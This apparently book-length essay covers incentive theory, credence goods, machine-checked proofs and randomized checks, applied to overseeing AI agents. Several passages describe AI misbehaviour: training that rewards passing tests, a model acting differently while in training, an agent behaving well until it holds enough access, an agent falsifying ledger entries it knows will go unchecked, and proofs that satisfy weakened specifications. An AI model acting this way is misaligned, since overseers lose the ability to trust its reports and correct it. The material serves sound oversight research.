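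In a simple version of the model, a worker divides her attention between two tasks, spending t₁ on one and t₂ on the other. The employer sees a noisy measure of each, x₁ and x₂, and pays

α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β,

where α₁ and α₂ are piece rates and β is a fixed wage. Suppose that work tires her equally whichever task she does, so that her cost depends only on the total t₁ + t₂. If α₁ is higher than α₂, she can earn more by moving an hour from the second task to the first, and the move costs her nothing. She keeps moving hours until the second task gets none. She will therefore attend to both tasks only if the two rates are equal. If the employer has no measure of the second task, α₂ is zero, and α₁ must be zero as well.

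The best contract may therefore be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure one task very well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. This depends on the worker being willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as most salaried teachers are. If the employer can measure the second task but only noisily, that is a reason to weaken the incentives for both tasks. Piece rates based on noisy measures make the worker's income unpredictable, which reduces the two parties' joint gain by ½rαᵀΣα, where α lists the piece rates, r is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes the noise. A high rate on the noisy measure would add a lot of this risk, and a high rate on the clean measure alone would draw the worker's attention away from the other task.

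Employers can also change how they divide tasks among workers. Holmström and Milgrom find that employers do best to make one person responsible for each task and to group tasks by how easy they are to measure. One worker then does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, and another does the rest for a steady wage. For example, a school could have different teachers for basic skills and higher-level thinking.

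An employer can also protect a hard-to-measure task by restricting the activities that compete with it. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run personal errands during the day, because she loses income for each hour away. An official on a fixed salary loses no pay, so the employer does better to forbid outside activities. Holmström and Milgrom describe such constraints as substitutes for performance incentives and argue that firms rely on them most where they find performance hard to assess.

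### Inspections and complaints

An overseer short of time must also decide which cases to look at. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators check a sample of an agency's decisions for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because patrols use up time on decisions nobody objects to, and a sample misses many violations that the people affected would have reported.

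Holmström's model can accommodate an employer who investigates effort only when the result falls below some level, which saves the cost of looking into good results, or one who investigates at random. Random checks can be very cheap if they are accurate and the penalty is large. If a worker saves $10 by skipping a safety test and loses $1,000 when caught, checking slightly more than one job in a hundred makes skipping unprofitable on average.

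Complaints bring in facts the overseer never saw, because the people affected were there. But complaints depend on someone noticing the harm in time. A company that waits for complaints about its file-deleting agent may hear nothing until a court asks for a document that no longer exists. Checking a random sample of deletions against the legal department's register would find the mistake sooner. Complaints are also a poor guide when the people affected can't tell that anything went wrong. A driver whose car runs again has no reason to complain about a repair it didn't need.

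### Experts who diagnose the problem and sell the cure

A mechanic sees the engine and the driver doesn't, so the driver has to accept the mechanic's account of what is wrong. Car repair is a *credence good*, a term Darby and Karni introduced in 1973 for a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city are other examples. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses markets for credence goods.

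The mechanic can cheat in several ways. *Undertreatment* means doing a cheap repair when the car needs an expensive one. *Overtreatment* means doing an expensive repair when a cheap one would have been enough. *Overcharging* means doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one. Undertreatment leaves the driver with a car that doesn't work, but after overtreatment or overcharging the car runs just as it would after an honest repair.

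People who can judge the work for themselves seem to be treated differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The two groups may differ in more than knowledge, but we would expect this gap if some surgeons overtreat patients who can't check the diagnosis.

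Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep an expert honest about treatment even when the customer cannot see the diagnosis. Suppose a minor repair costs the mechanic 2 and a major one 6, and a working car is worth 10 to the driver. The major repair fixes either fault, and half of all broken cars need it. Drivers know these figures but not what is wrong with their own car. A driver who stays away from the garage gets 1.6.

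Under *liability*, the mechanic must do a repair that fixes the car, but the driver can't see which repair she did. If the higher price on her list is 8, she will charge 8 every time, since nobody can prove that a repair was minor. Her income is then fixed, so she does the cheapest repair that works, which is a minor repair for a minor fault and a major repair for a major one. The driver pays too much for some repairs, but he always gets the right one and only needs to check that the car runs.

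Under *verifiability*, the driver can see which repair the mechanic did, but not whether the car needed it. The price list now determines what the mechanic will do:

- At prices of 6 and 8, she earns 4 on a minor repair and 2 on a major one, so she always does the minor repair and half the cars stay broken.
- At prices of 4 and 10, she earns 2 on a minor repair and 4 on a major one, so she always does the major repair.
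- At prices of 6 and 10, she earns 4 either way and has no reason to misdiagnose.

Drivers can work out from the price list whether to expect undertreatment or overtreatment. They will pay at most 3 (in whole units) if they expect undertreatment and at most 8 if they expect overtreatment, so the mechanic would earn 1 or 2 per car. She would earn 4 with equal margins, so in theory she chooses them herself.

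The driver cannot tell in either case whether the repair was honest, because the car can run even after a dishonest one. Liability and equal margins make dishonest repairs impossible or pointless, so the driver no longer needs to detect them. Equal margins are the weaker protection because they remove the mechanic's reason to cheat without giving her a reason to be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer have to assume that an expert who earns the same either way does the right thing.

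The results also require the customer to stay with the expert after the diagnosis. If drivers can cheaply get a second opinion, a rival can offer only minor repairs and charge less than the flat price. The flat-price mechanic is then left with the cars that need major repairs and has to raise her price. Drivers end up paying for two diagnoses.

### An experiment with 936 participants

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested these predictions on 936 students. The students played for real money, with the costs and values of the example above. They traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. In each round, sellers posted two prices, and each customer decided whether to trade. The seller then learned what the customer needed, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices. Dulleck and colleagues created 16 versions of the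 market by independently varying liability, verifiability, whether customers could recognize a seller from earlier rounds, and whether they could choose among sellers.

The table gives the results for customers who could neither recognize nor choose their seller. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved. Undertreatment is the share of customers needing the expensive treatment who got the cheap one.

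| | Customers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | impossible | 75% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% | impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | impossible | impossible |

In theory, either liability or verifiability alone should be enough for full efficiency. Liability came close, but verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency. The 2006 paper had opened with the common advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car, but in 2011 Dulleck and colleagues withdrew that advice as a remedy.

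Verifiability failed partly because sellers posted equal margins in only about 4% of cases. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which reward undertreatment. Sellers may have chosen them because they would split the gains evenly if the seller were honest. Equal margins did not work well either. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, while a customer with a minor problem gains 6 from honest treatment and 2 from overtreatment. Sellers overtreated 38% of the time at these prices. They had no money at stake in the choice, so their other preferences decided it. Dulleck and colleagues think sellers overtreated because they disliked earning less than the customer, and overtreatment leaves both with 2.

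The same variety of motives made the unprotected market work better than predicted. In theory nobody would trade there, but 27% of its sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. When customers could recognize sellers, they trusted them more and trade in that market rose from 45% to 63%, but undertreatment did not fall. Competition lowered prices and brought in more customers, but without liability sellers still often provided too little treatment.

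Liability in this experiment was stricter than in court. Customers did not have to sue, because the software stored what each customer needed and did not let the seller provide less. Dulleck and colleagues point out that real liability requires proof of the outcome, which is hard to give when, for instance, a patient says the pain is still there. The outcome may also depend on how the customer behaves after the treatment. The experiment therefore supports enforcing a sufficient result where someone can establish what is sufficient.

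### Which of these supports an AI agent lacks

In Holmström's model, the worker wants money and dislikes effort, and nothing the employer does will change that. An AI agent earns no wage, and the nearest equivalent is the reward that developers give a model during training, but this reward also shapes what the model goes on to pursue. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that most economic models treat the other party's aims as fixed, whereas training can change an AI's aims in response to its past actions. It adds that an AI that knows it is in training may want to avoid such changes, and may act differently as a result.

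The multitask problem does not depend on wages. If a developer rewards a coding agent only for passing tests, training favours whatever passes them, and the agent neglects readable code, much as a school that pays for scores neglects creative writing. The remedy of a fixed wage is harder to apply to AI. It works because most people do a fair amount of decent work without a bonus. A developer who removes a misleading reward has to rely on whatever habits the model already has.

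Reputation gives a mechanic a reason to treat a customer well, since the customer may come back. An AI agent that keeps no memory between tasks lacks this reason, and when its developer replaces the model, the old model's record is only weak evidence about the new one. The company that sells the agent has a reputation, so customers can discipline the company, but the company must still find a way to control the agent.

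Ouchi recommends relying on professional norms when managers can judge neither the work nor its results, and many tasks that people give to AI agents are like this. Developers can train a model to follow stated principles, much as doctors are trained. But Ouchi warns that evaluation in a clan, his term for a group governed by shared values, is subtle and slow, so a group whose members lack commitment can go badly wrong before anyone corrects it. Employers can at least draw on long experience of how training and shared work form a human colleague's values.

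Some economists have begun to adapt the theory to AI agents. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models a designer who doesn't fully know an agent's goals or abilities and can't fully observe its actions, but can control its access to tools, computing power and other systems. Tian separates what an agent can do from what the designer permits it to do, and treats future permissions as a reward for present behaviour. Knowing the agent's goals and abilities would not in general solve the designer's problem, because the agent's actions would still be hidden. Better monitoring gives the designer more options, but it may not be best to disclose everything the monitoring reveals.

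Tian's theorems are about agents that respond to incentives, and a promise of wider access motivates only an agent that values access. An agent that wants access for a harmful purpose might behave well until it has enough. The theory can allow for this if the designer knows that such agents are possible and what they could do with the access, but the designer is often unsure of these things.

On the related problem of an agent with abilities that nobody anticipated, AISI's agenda cites a 2015 result by Carroll that paying a fixed share of output is the best contract when the employer doesn't know everything the worker could do. Suppose a worker gets 10% of output, and the employer knows of one method, which produces 1,000 at a personal cost to her of 20 and so leaves her with 80. She will switch to a method the employer doesn't know about only if it leaves her with at least 80. That method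 must therefore produce at least 800, so the employer keeps at least 720 whatever the method is.

The guarantee fails if an unknown method could cause a loss that the worker doesn't share. For example, a method that usually produces 1,000 but has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the company would still pay the worker 90 on average. Carroll's result assumes that no such method exists, and AISI does not want to make that assumption about AI. An agent with access to a company's email and storage could well do more damage than its usual output is worth.

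Liability worked best of the protections in the credence-goods experiment, where the software enforced it by rejecting any treatment that fell short. This kind of liability works even if the agent doesn't want anything. A court can make the company behind an AI agent pay damages, but it can't fine the agent. An overseer can, however, reject the agent's work automatically wherever a program can establish that a result is good enough. Mathematicians have such a program for proofs, but none exists for most repairs and medical treatments.

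## Machine-checked proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It is that every point where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code, but no paper. A day later, the communities that maintain the code's programming language and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, on grounds that did not involve following the argument.

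### What a proof assistant does

The language is Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is software for writing proofs that a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic. Its users build on Mathlib, a shared library that contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

People and AI models rarely write out every logical step in Lean. They write short commands, and Lean's search programs fill in the steps between. These programs may contain mistakes, but they output a complete record of the proof, which a small program called the *kernel* then checks. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the result's reliability depends on the kernel and not on the programs that found the steps.

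The kernel treats each statement as a description of what a proof of it must look like, and checks that the proof fits. A proof of "A and B" must contain a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" must be a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone can supply a function that takes numbers m = 2a and n = 2b and returns a + b together with a proof that m + n = 2(a + b). The kernel checks that each piece has the right form, and this check doesn't depend on why anyone thought of a + b.

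### Checking the Riemann proof

Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted his first results on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. Sutherland also exported the proof to a data file of about 62 gigabytes and ran other checkers on it. Nanoda, written independently of Lean's kernel, accepted the proof in 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

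Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo recompiled the files and ran both Lean's kernel and nanoda. He reports no errors in any of the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of other people also compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Compiling Lean code can run programs hidden in it, so the final checks used the exported file, which contains nothing that can run.

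On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same statements. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it in five hours, and all six accepted it. The shorter version should help people who want to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true before a readable account of the proof was finished.

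A few of the checks gave no answer at first. Older versions of two checkers did not support one construction in the proof, and a third checker hit its step limit on five files, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit. These failures of *completeness*, the property that a checker usually accepts true claims, caused some delay. A failure of *soundness*, the property that a checker rarely accepts false claims, would have been much worse, because people would have believed a theorem that nobody had proved.

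### What the overseer must know or trust

Someone who relies on a machine-checked proof needs the right statement, the right definitions, acceptable axioms and a sound checker. If all four are in place and the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is true whoever wrote the proof and whatever their motives, so what that person can see is enough to accept it. A rejected proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, since a true theorem can have a bad proof.

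Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. In ordinary notation, it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement sixteen months before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude did not choose what they had to prove. After the release, Lean users put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

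Definitions can take much longer to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions and that most of the unusual groups on the list are not yet in Mathlib. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are correct is that the proof succeeded. If a group were defined wrongly, the list would probably leave out a real one, and the theorem would be false.

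Familiar words can also have unfamiliar definitions. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026), an AI agent translated into Lean the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version is false, though it looks right, because Mathlib defines an inverse for every matrix, using the zero matrix for those that ordinarily have none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions without containing the identity. One of three human reviewers gave the translation 10 out of 10.

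Axioms are statements that a proof may assume. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom, so checkers list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One of these lets a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other.

The checker can also be wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda in July 2026 because each had a bug. Lean now comes with several extra checkers. The con-leche checker has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. Lean's creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof under close human supervision, and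 that Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

Versions of Claude helped to produce both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers, which might worry an overseer. Several checkers give protection only if one fault is unlikely to affect them all. But other people wrote nanoda and the official kernel, in different programming languages. The remaining risks are in the compilers, the computers and set theory. Breitner, who supervised the work on the checker that Claude helped to produce, adds in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

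### Certificates

A Lean proof is an example of a *certificate*, extra material that comes with an answer and lets anyone check the answer without trusting whoever produced it or following their reasoning. Many certificates are much simpler. Suppose a courier has crates weighing 14, 23, 31, 38, 47 and 52 kilograms, and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly 113 kilograms. Finding such a set may take many attempts, but anyone who is told "yes" and given the set 23, 38 and 52 can check the answer by adding the three numbers.

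The class *NP* consists of the yes-or-no questions that have short, quickly checkable certificates whenever the answer is yes. More exactly, a question belongs to NP if there is a fast checker V such that, for every case x,

the answer for x is yes ⇔ there is a short certificate c for which V(x, c) accepts.

"Fast" and "short" mean that the running time of V and the length of c grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The left-to-right direction of the condition is completeness, which means every true "yes" has a certificate, and the right-to-left direction is soundness, which means no certificate works for a false "yes". The definition doesn't limit how hard the certificate is to find.

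Now suppose the courier asks how many sets of crates weigh 113 kilograms. There are two, because 14, 47 and 52 also work. Listing both sets proves there are at least two, but doesn't rule out a third. The courier can try all 64 combinations of six crates, but 60 crates have more than a billion billion combinations, and the list of solutions may itself be too long to read. Nobody knows a general way to produce a short certificate of the exact count that the courier could check alone, though a checker who can also question the producer can verify more.

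It is harder still to certify that a program works on every input. An input on which the program fails is a short certificate that it is faulty, but a certificate that it works must cover every input, and a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. For programs whose inputs can be any length, no checker can accept a certificate for every correct program without also accepting one for some faulty program. Many programs still have short proofs. For example, one line of algebra shows that a program that returns n + n returns an even number for every whole number n.

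### Is checking easier than finding?

Wei argued in 2025 that this asymmetry determines what AI will learn to do. Under his *verifier's law*, the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A checker can handle many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
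- The check can rank solutions by quality.

A model in training tries something, gets a score and adjusts, so fast and accurate scores let it learn more. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

Mathematical results from 2026 largely support his view. Hales recalls that people needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The same month, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, and published a Lean proof. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so attempts have no natural ranking, but Wei notes that developers can average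 the results of many attempts.

The evidence is weaker for his claim that AI will solve all such tasks. If a problem stays open, a defender can say that it has no solution or that AI needs more time. Also, not every result in 2026 came with a formal check. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 55% of them had no Lean code, according to Xena. Three papers from that group have since been retracted because of a sign error.

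The researcher John Wentworth objected in 2022 that checking is not generally easier than finding. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. For example, a short program can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds any. Nobody could have shown whether that program would stop until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Wentworth thinks checking is especially hard when a claim covers all possible inputs, or when an adversary can look for a case that will fool the checker.

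The usual reply is that the overseer can ask for a program together with a proof that it halts, and reject any program whose proof they can't check. For a program that counts down from a whole number to zero, the proof can be that the number falls by one at each step and can't go below zero. Checking the answer to any fixed yes-or-no question also need not be harder than solving it, because a checker who knows how to solve it can ignore the proof and work out the answer. Wentworth's example instead compares writing one program of the author's choice with judging every program that anyone could write, which is a different task.

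Requiring a machine-checked proof also protects against a malicious author, as long as the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. If a person reviews the code instead, the author can search for unsafe code that looks safe to that person. However, an overseer who requires proofs must reject good work whose author can't prove that it is good.

Wentworth's objection is harder to answer when nobody can write down the claim to be proved. A working attack proves that a program has a particular security hole. Fixing that hole doesn't prove there are no others, and "no security holes" has no complete formal definition. Wentworth also gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values. An AI could supply a valid proof that one refrigerator is best, but the buyer still wouldn't know whether the proof makes the right assumptions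 about what they value.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a simple requirement can go wrong on its way into formal language. Suppose the company from the earlier example wants a program that deletes files more than seven years old unless they are under legal hold. Its engineers first write this specification:

for every file f, if f is on hold, the program does not delete f.

A program that does nothing satisfies it, and the proof takes one line. The engineers then ask for more:

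for every file f, the program deletes f if and only if f is more than seven years old and not on hold.

A program that does nothing now fails if there are old files to delete. But if "delete" means removing the file's name from the folder, a program can delete the right files, erase the contents of all the others and still pass. So the engineers also need to require that the contents of every remaining file stay the same. Even then, the proof relies on the hold markers in the computer, and can't show that they match the court's orders.

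A false formal statement does limited harm, because nobody can prove it with a sound checker. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. The correct version is that there is a point x at which the function is at least as large as at every point y. If a translator changes the order, so that for every y there is some x at which the function is at least as large as at y, the statement is trivially true, since x can be y.

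How often this happens depends on the task and the model. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate 20 research papers on mathematical optimization into Lean. Every project passed Lean's checks with no gaps in the proofs. Experts then compared 494 definitions, theorems and other items with the papers and found that 473 (95.7%) kept the original meaning. The other 21 were spread over seven papers, and in the worst case a quarter of a paper's items were wrong. When the system repeatedly failed to prove a statement, it was allowed to add assumptions that it judged to be missing. Some of these were implicit in the original paper, but in at least one case the system assumed key facts that it should have proved.

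Zhang and colleagues measured a larger gap with an older model, GPT-5.2, which translated 227 statements from university textbooks. With tools, 87.2% of the model's translations compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but raised the share that the judges accepted by only 27. The agent often repaired the code in ways that changed the statement's meaning.

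Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and rejected 54 that compiled, but a review by two newer models found real errors in only four. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so they may also contain errors. The result also shows why a weaker judge becomes less useful as the work improves. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are bad, just 8% of its rejections are correct.

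Software specifications have the same problem. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), only 65.2% of 14,934 specifications that had passed a verifier reached the benchmark's threshold for correctness, and many also accepted wrong outputs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that AI models wrote for faulty programs. When a specification let the faulty program pass, it was usually because the code had misled the model, not because the specification was too weak. An overseer should therefore have the specification written from the original requirement, preferably by someone who has not seen the program.

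A formal proof may also leave a written argument unchecked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in its paper. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but a reader can't infer from it that the written proof is correct. In other cases the code proves less than the paper's main result. Xena counted about 38 such cases among 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For one paper on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. A reader can find this out by comparing the theorem stated in the code with the one in the paper, without reading either proof.

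## Checking a few details chosen by the overseer

Most work that people give to AI agents comes without a proof that a computer can check. An overseer may still be able to accept a large piece of work after checking a small part of it, if the overseer, not the agent, chooses the part.

### Drawing entries at random

Suppose an agent has entered 10,000 payments in a company's ledger. The overseer picks entries at random and compares each with the bank's own records. If 5% of the entries are wrong, each pick has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance that 59 picks all miss the errors is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The overseer will therefore find at least one error about 95% of the time by checking only 0.6% of the entries.

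The same 59 draws would be enough for a ledger of ten million entries, because the calculation depends on the share of wrong entries. If a share f of the entries is wrong, n draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and getting this below 5% takes about 3/f draws. Auditors use tables of such sample sizes. An audit guide from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, HUD (2011), gives a sample size of 48 for auditors who want 90% confidence, can tolerate a 5% exception rate and accept no exceptions in the sample.

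If only one of the 10,000 entries is wrong, an auditor who checks 59 at random has about a 0.6% chance of finding it, and would have to check 9,500 for a 95% chance. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that few entries are wrong, but almost no evidence that none are. That may be enough if each error costs a few dollars, but not if a single error could send the company's savings to a stranger. Auditors can make large false entries easier to catch by drawing dollars at random instead of entries. If a ledger totals $10 million and one false entry accounts for $500,000, each dollar drawn has a 5% chance of belonging to that entry, and an auditor who draws 59 has about a 95% chance of finding it.

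The overseer must draw the entries after the agent has finished the ledger, because an agent that knew the 59 entries in advance could get those right and falsify all the others. As we saw earlier, an overseer who can't tell two situations apart gains nothing by choosing a verdict at random. Choosing at random which entries to check does help, because the agent can't know which errors would go unchecked. The draw must also come from a complete list. A payment that the agent left out of the ledger can't be drawn from it, so the overseer should also draw payments from the bank's records and look for them in the ledger.

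### Making a single error show up

For some tasks, the overseer can ask a question whose answer depends on every entry at once, so even a single error is likely to show. Freivalds published such a test in 1977 for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The lecture notes *CSE525* (Alexandrova and Lei, 2013) explain how it works.

An agent receives two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. The overseer tosses a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones, then computes A(Br) and Cr. If C is the product, the two results are always equal, so a difference proves that C is wrong. For example, let

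A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51],

where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry of C should be 50. If the coins give r = (1, 1), then A(Br) = (41, 93) but Cr = (41, 94), and the overseer rejects C. If they give r = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the overseer misses the error.

A wrong matrix passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, and suppose that D has a nonzero entry in row i and column j. Once every coin except the j-th has been tossed, the j-th coin decides whether that entry is added to the i-th number in Dr, so the number can be zero for heads or for tails but not for both. The overseer tosses fresh coins in each round, so a wrong matrix passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

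If A and B have 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method of multiplying them takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take 60 million. If C had a single wrong entry, an overseer who instead recomputed 20 randomly chosen entries would find it only once in 50,000 attempts. As with the ledger, the overseer has to flip the coins after the agent has given its answer. An agent that knew in advance that r would be (1, 1) could return 44 and 49 as the second row, which are both wrong but have the right sum.

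Alexandrova and Lei describe a similar test for whether two distant databases are identical. One side treats its database as a large number, divides it by a randomly chosen prime, and sends the prime and the remainder. The other side checks whether its own database leaves the same remainder. If two databases of n bits differ, the difference between the two numbers has at most n distinct prime factors, so dividing by a random prime from a large enough range will almost always give different remainders. For databases of a billion bits, sending two 45-bit numbers keeps the chance of missing a difference below 0.2%. An overseer could use this test to confirm that an agent had copied an archive exactly, as long as software outside the agent's control computed both remainders.

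### Interactive proofs

An overseer can check even more by questioning the agent. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) developed the theory. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that can do only a modest amount of computation. The verifier asks questions chosen by coin tosses, then accepts or rejects the claim. Completeness and soundness need to hold only with very high probability, but soundness must hold against every strategy the prover might use, so the verifier needs to trust only its own coin tosses. The paper compares a certificate to a proof in a book, and an interactive proof to one that a lecturer explains in class.

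Their first example concerns squares in arithmetic with remainders. If we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, the squares of 1 to 6 are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 3 is not a square. Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier of this. The verifier secretly picks a random number r from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. The verifier sends r² on heads and 3r² on tails, and the prover must say how the coin fell. r² is always a square, and 3r² never is because 3 is not a square, so a prover who can recognize squares always answers correctly. If the prover falsely claimed that 2 is not a square, the verifier would send r² or 2r². Both would be random squares, so the prover could only guess.

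When the divisor is 7, the verifier could list the squares. But nobody knows a fast way to recognize squares when the divisor has hundreds of digits and unknown prime factors. The verifier then can't tell squares from other numbers, but can still confirm that the prover can, and therefore that the claim is true.

Interaction greatly extends what a weak verifier can check. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that, by a famous theorem, every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory has an interactive proof. One such problem is the courier's question of exactly how many sets of crates weigh 113 kilograms.

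### When the work depends on people's judgment

These classical results require an exact description of the computation. Nobody can give one for writing a good legal contract, because its quality depends on how a person would judge each passage. Chen and colleagues model such tasks as computations that can ask a person questions or look things up in a database such as the web. The verifier has to confirm the result with far fewer questions than the computation used.

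No method can do this for every task. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues prove that a method exists when the computation is *robust*, meaning the result stays the same if a small share ε of the answers change. In the general version, the prover first sends checksums, short numbers computed from its full lists of questions and answers, so that it can't later adapt the lists to the verifier's choices. The verifier then picks a few of the questions and asks the person. The number of questions the person gets grows in proportion to 1/ε and hardly depends on how many the original computation asked. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge, can cover tasks that are not robust, but it requires other assumptions, including that one of the AIs is truthful.

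Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That works only if people make different mistakes. According to UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, human judges' biases are highly correlated, over time and between judges. If a misleading clause fools seven reviewers in ten, asking more reviewers makes a wrong majority answer more likely.

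### A person questioning a language model

A human overseer will also make mistakes while checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a protocol that allows for these mistakes, with a language model as the prover and a person as the verifier. The model makes a claim, which stays fixed, and the person has a limited number of rounds to examine it. In each round, the person asks for a detail, the model supplies it and the person checks it. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the passed checks add up to enough evidence. If the rounds run out first, the person also rejects the claim, although it may be true.

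For example, a conference organizer wants to know whether a schedule written by a model has any conflicts. The schedule has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joining a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. Anyone who compares the two entries can see the problem without knowing how the model built the schedule. Before the review, the organizer lists every requirement, for example that each speaker is available for their session and that no two sessions in the same room overlap. In each round, the organizer draws one requirement at random and checks it against the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a round checked without mistakes finds a violation with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model answers. The organizer may also ask the model to explain its choices, but the explanation doesn't count as evidence, because a bad schedule might come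 with a good explanation.

Let q be an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check. In the example, q = 1 − 1/J. Let c be a lower limit on the probability that the person executes the check correctly. Allowing for the person's mistakes, a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

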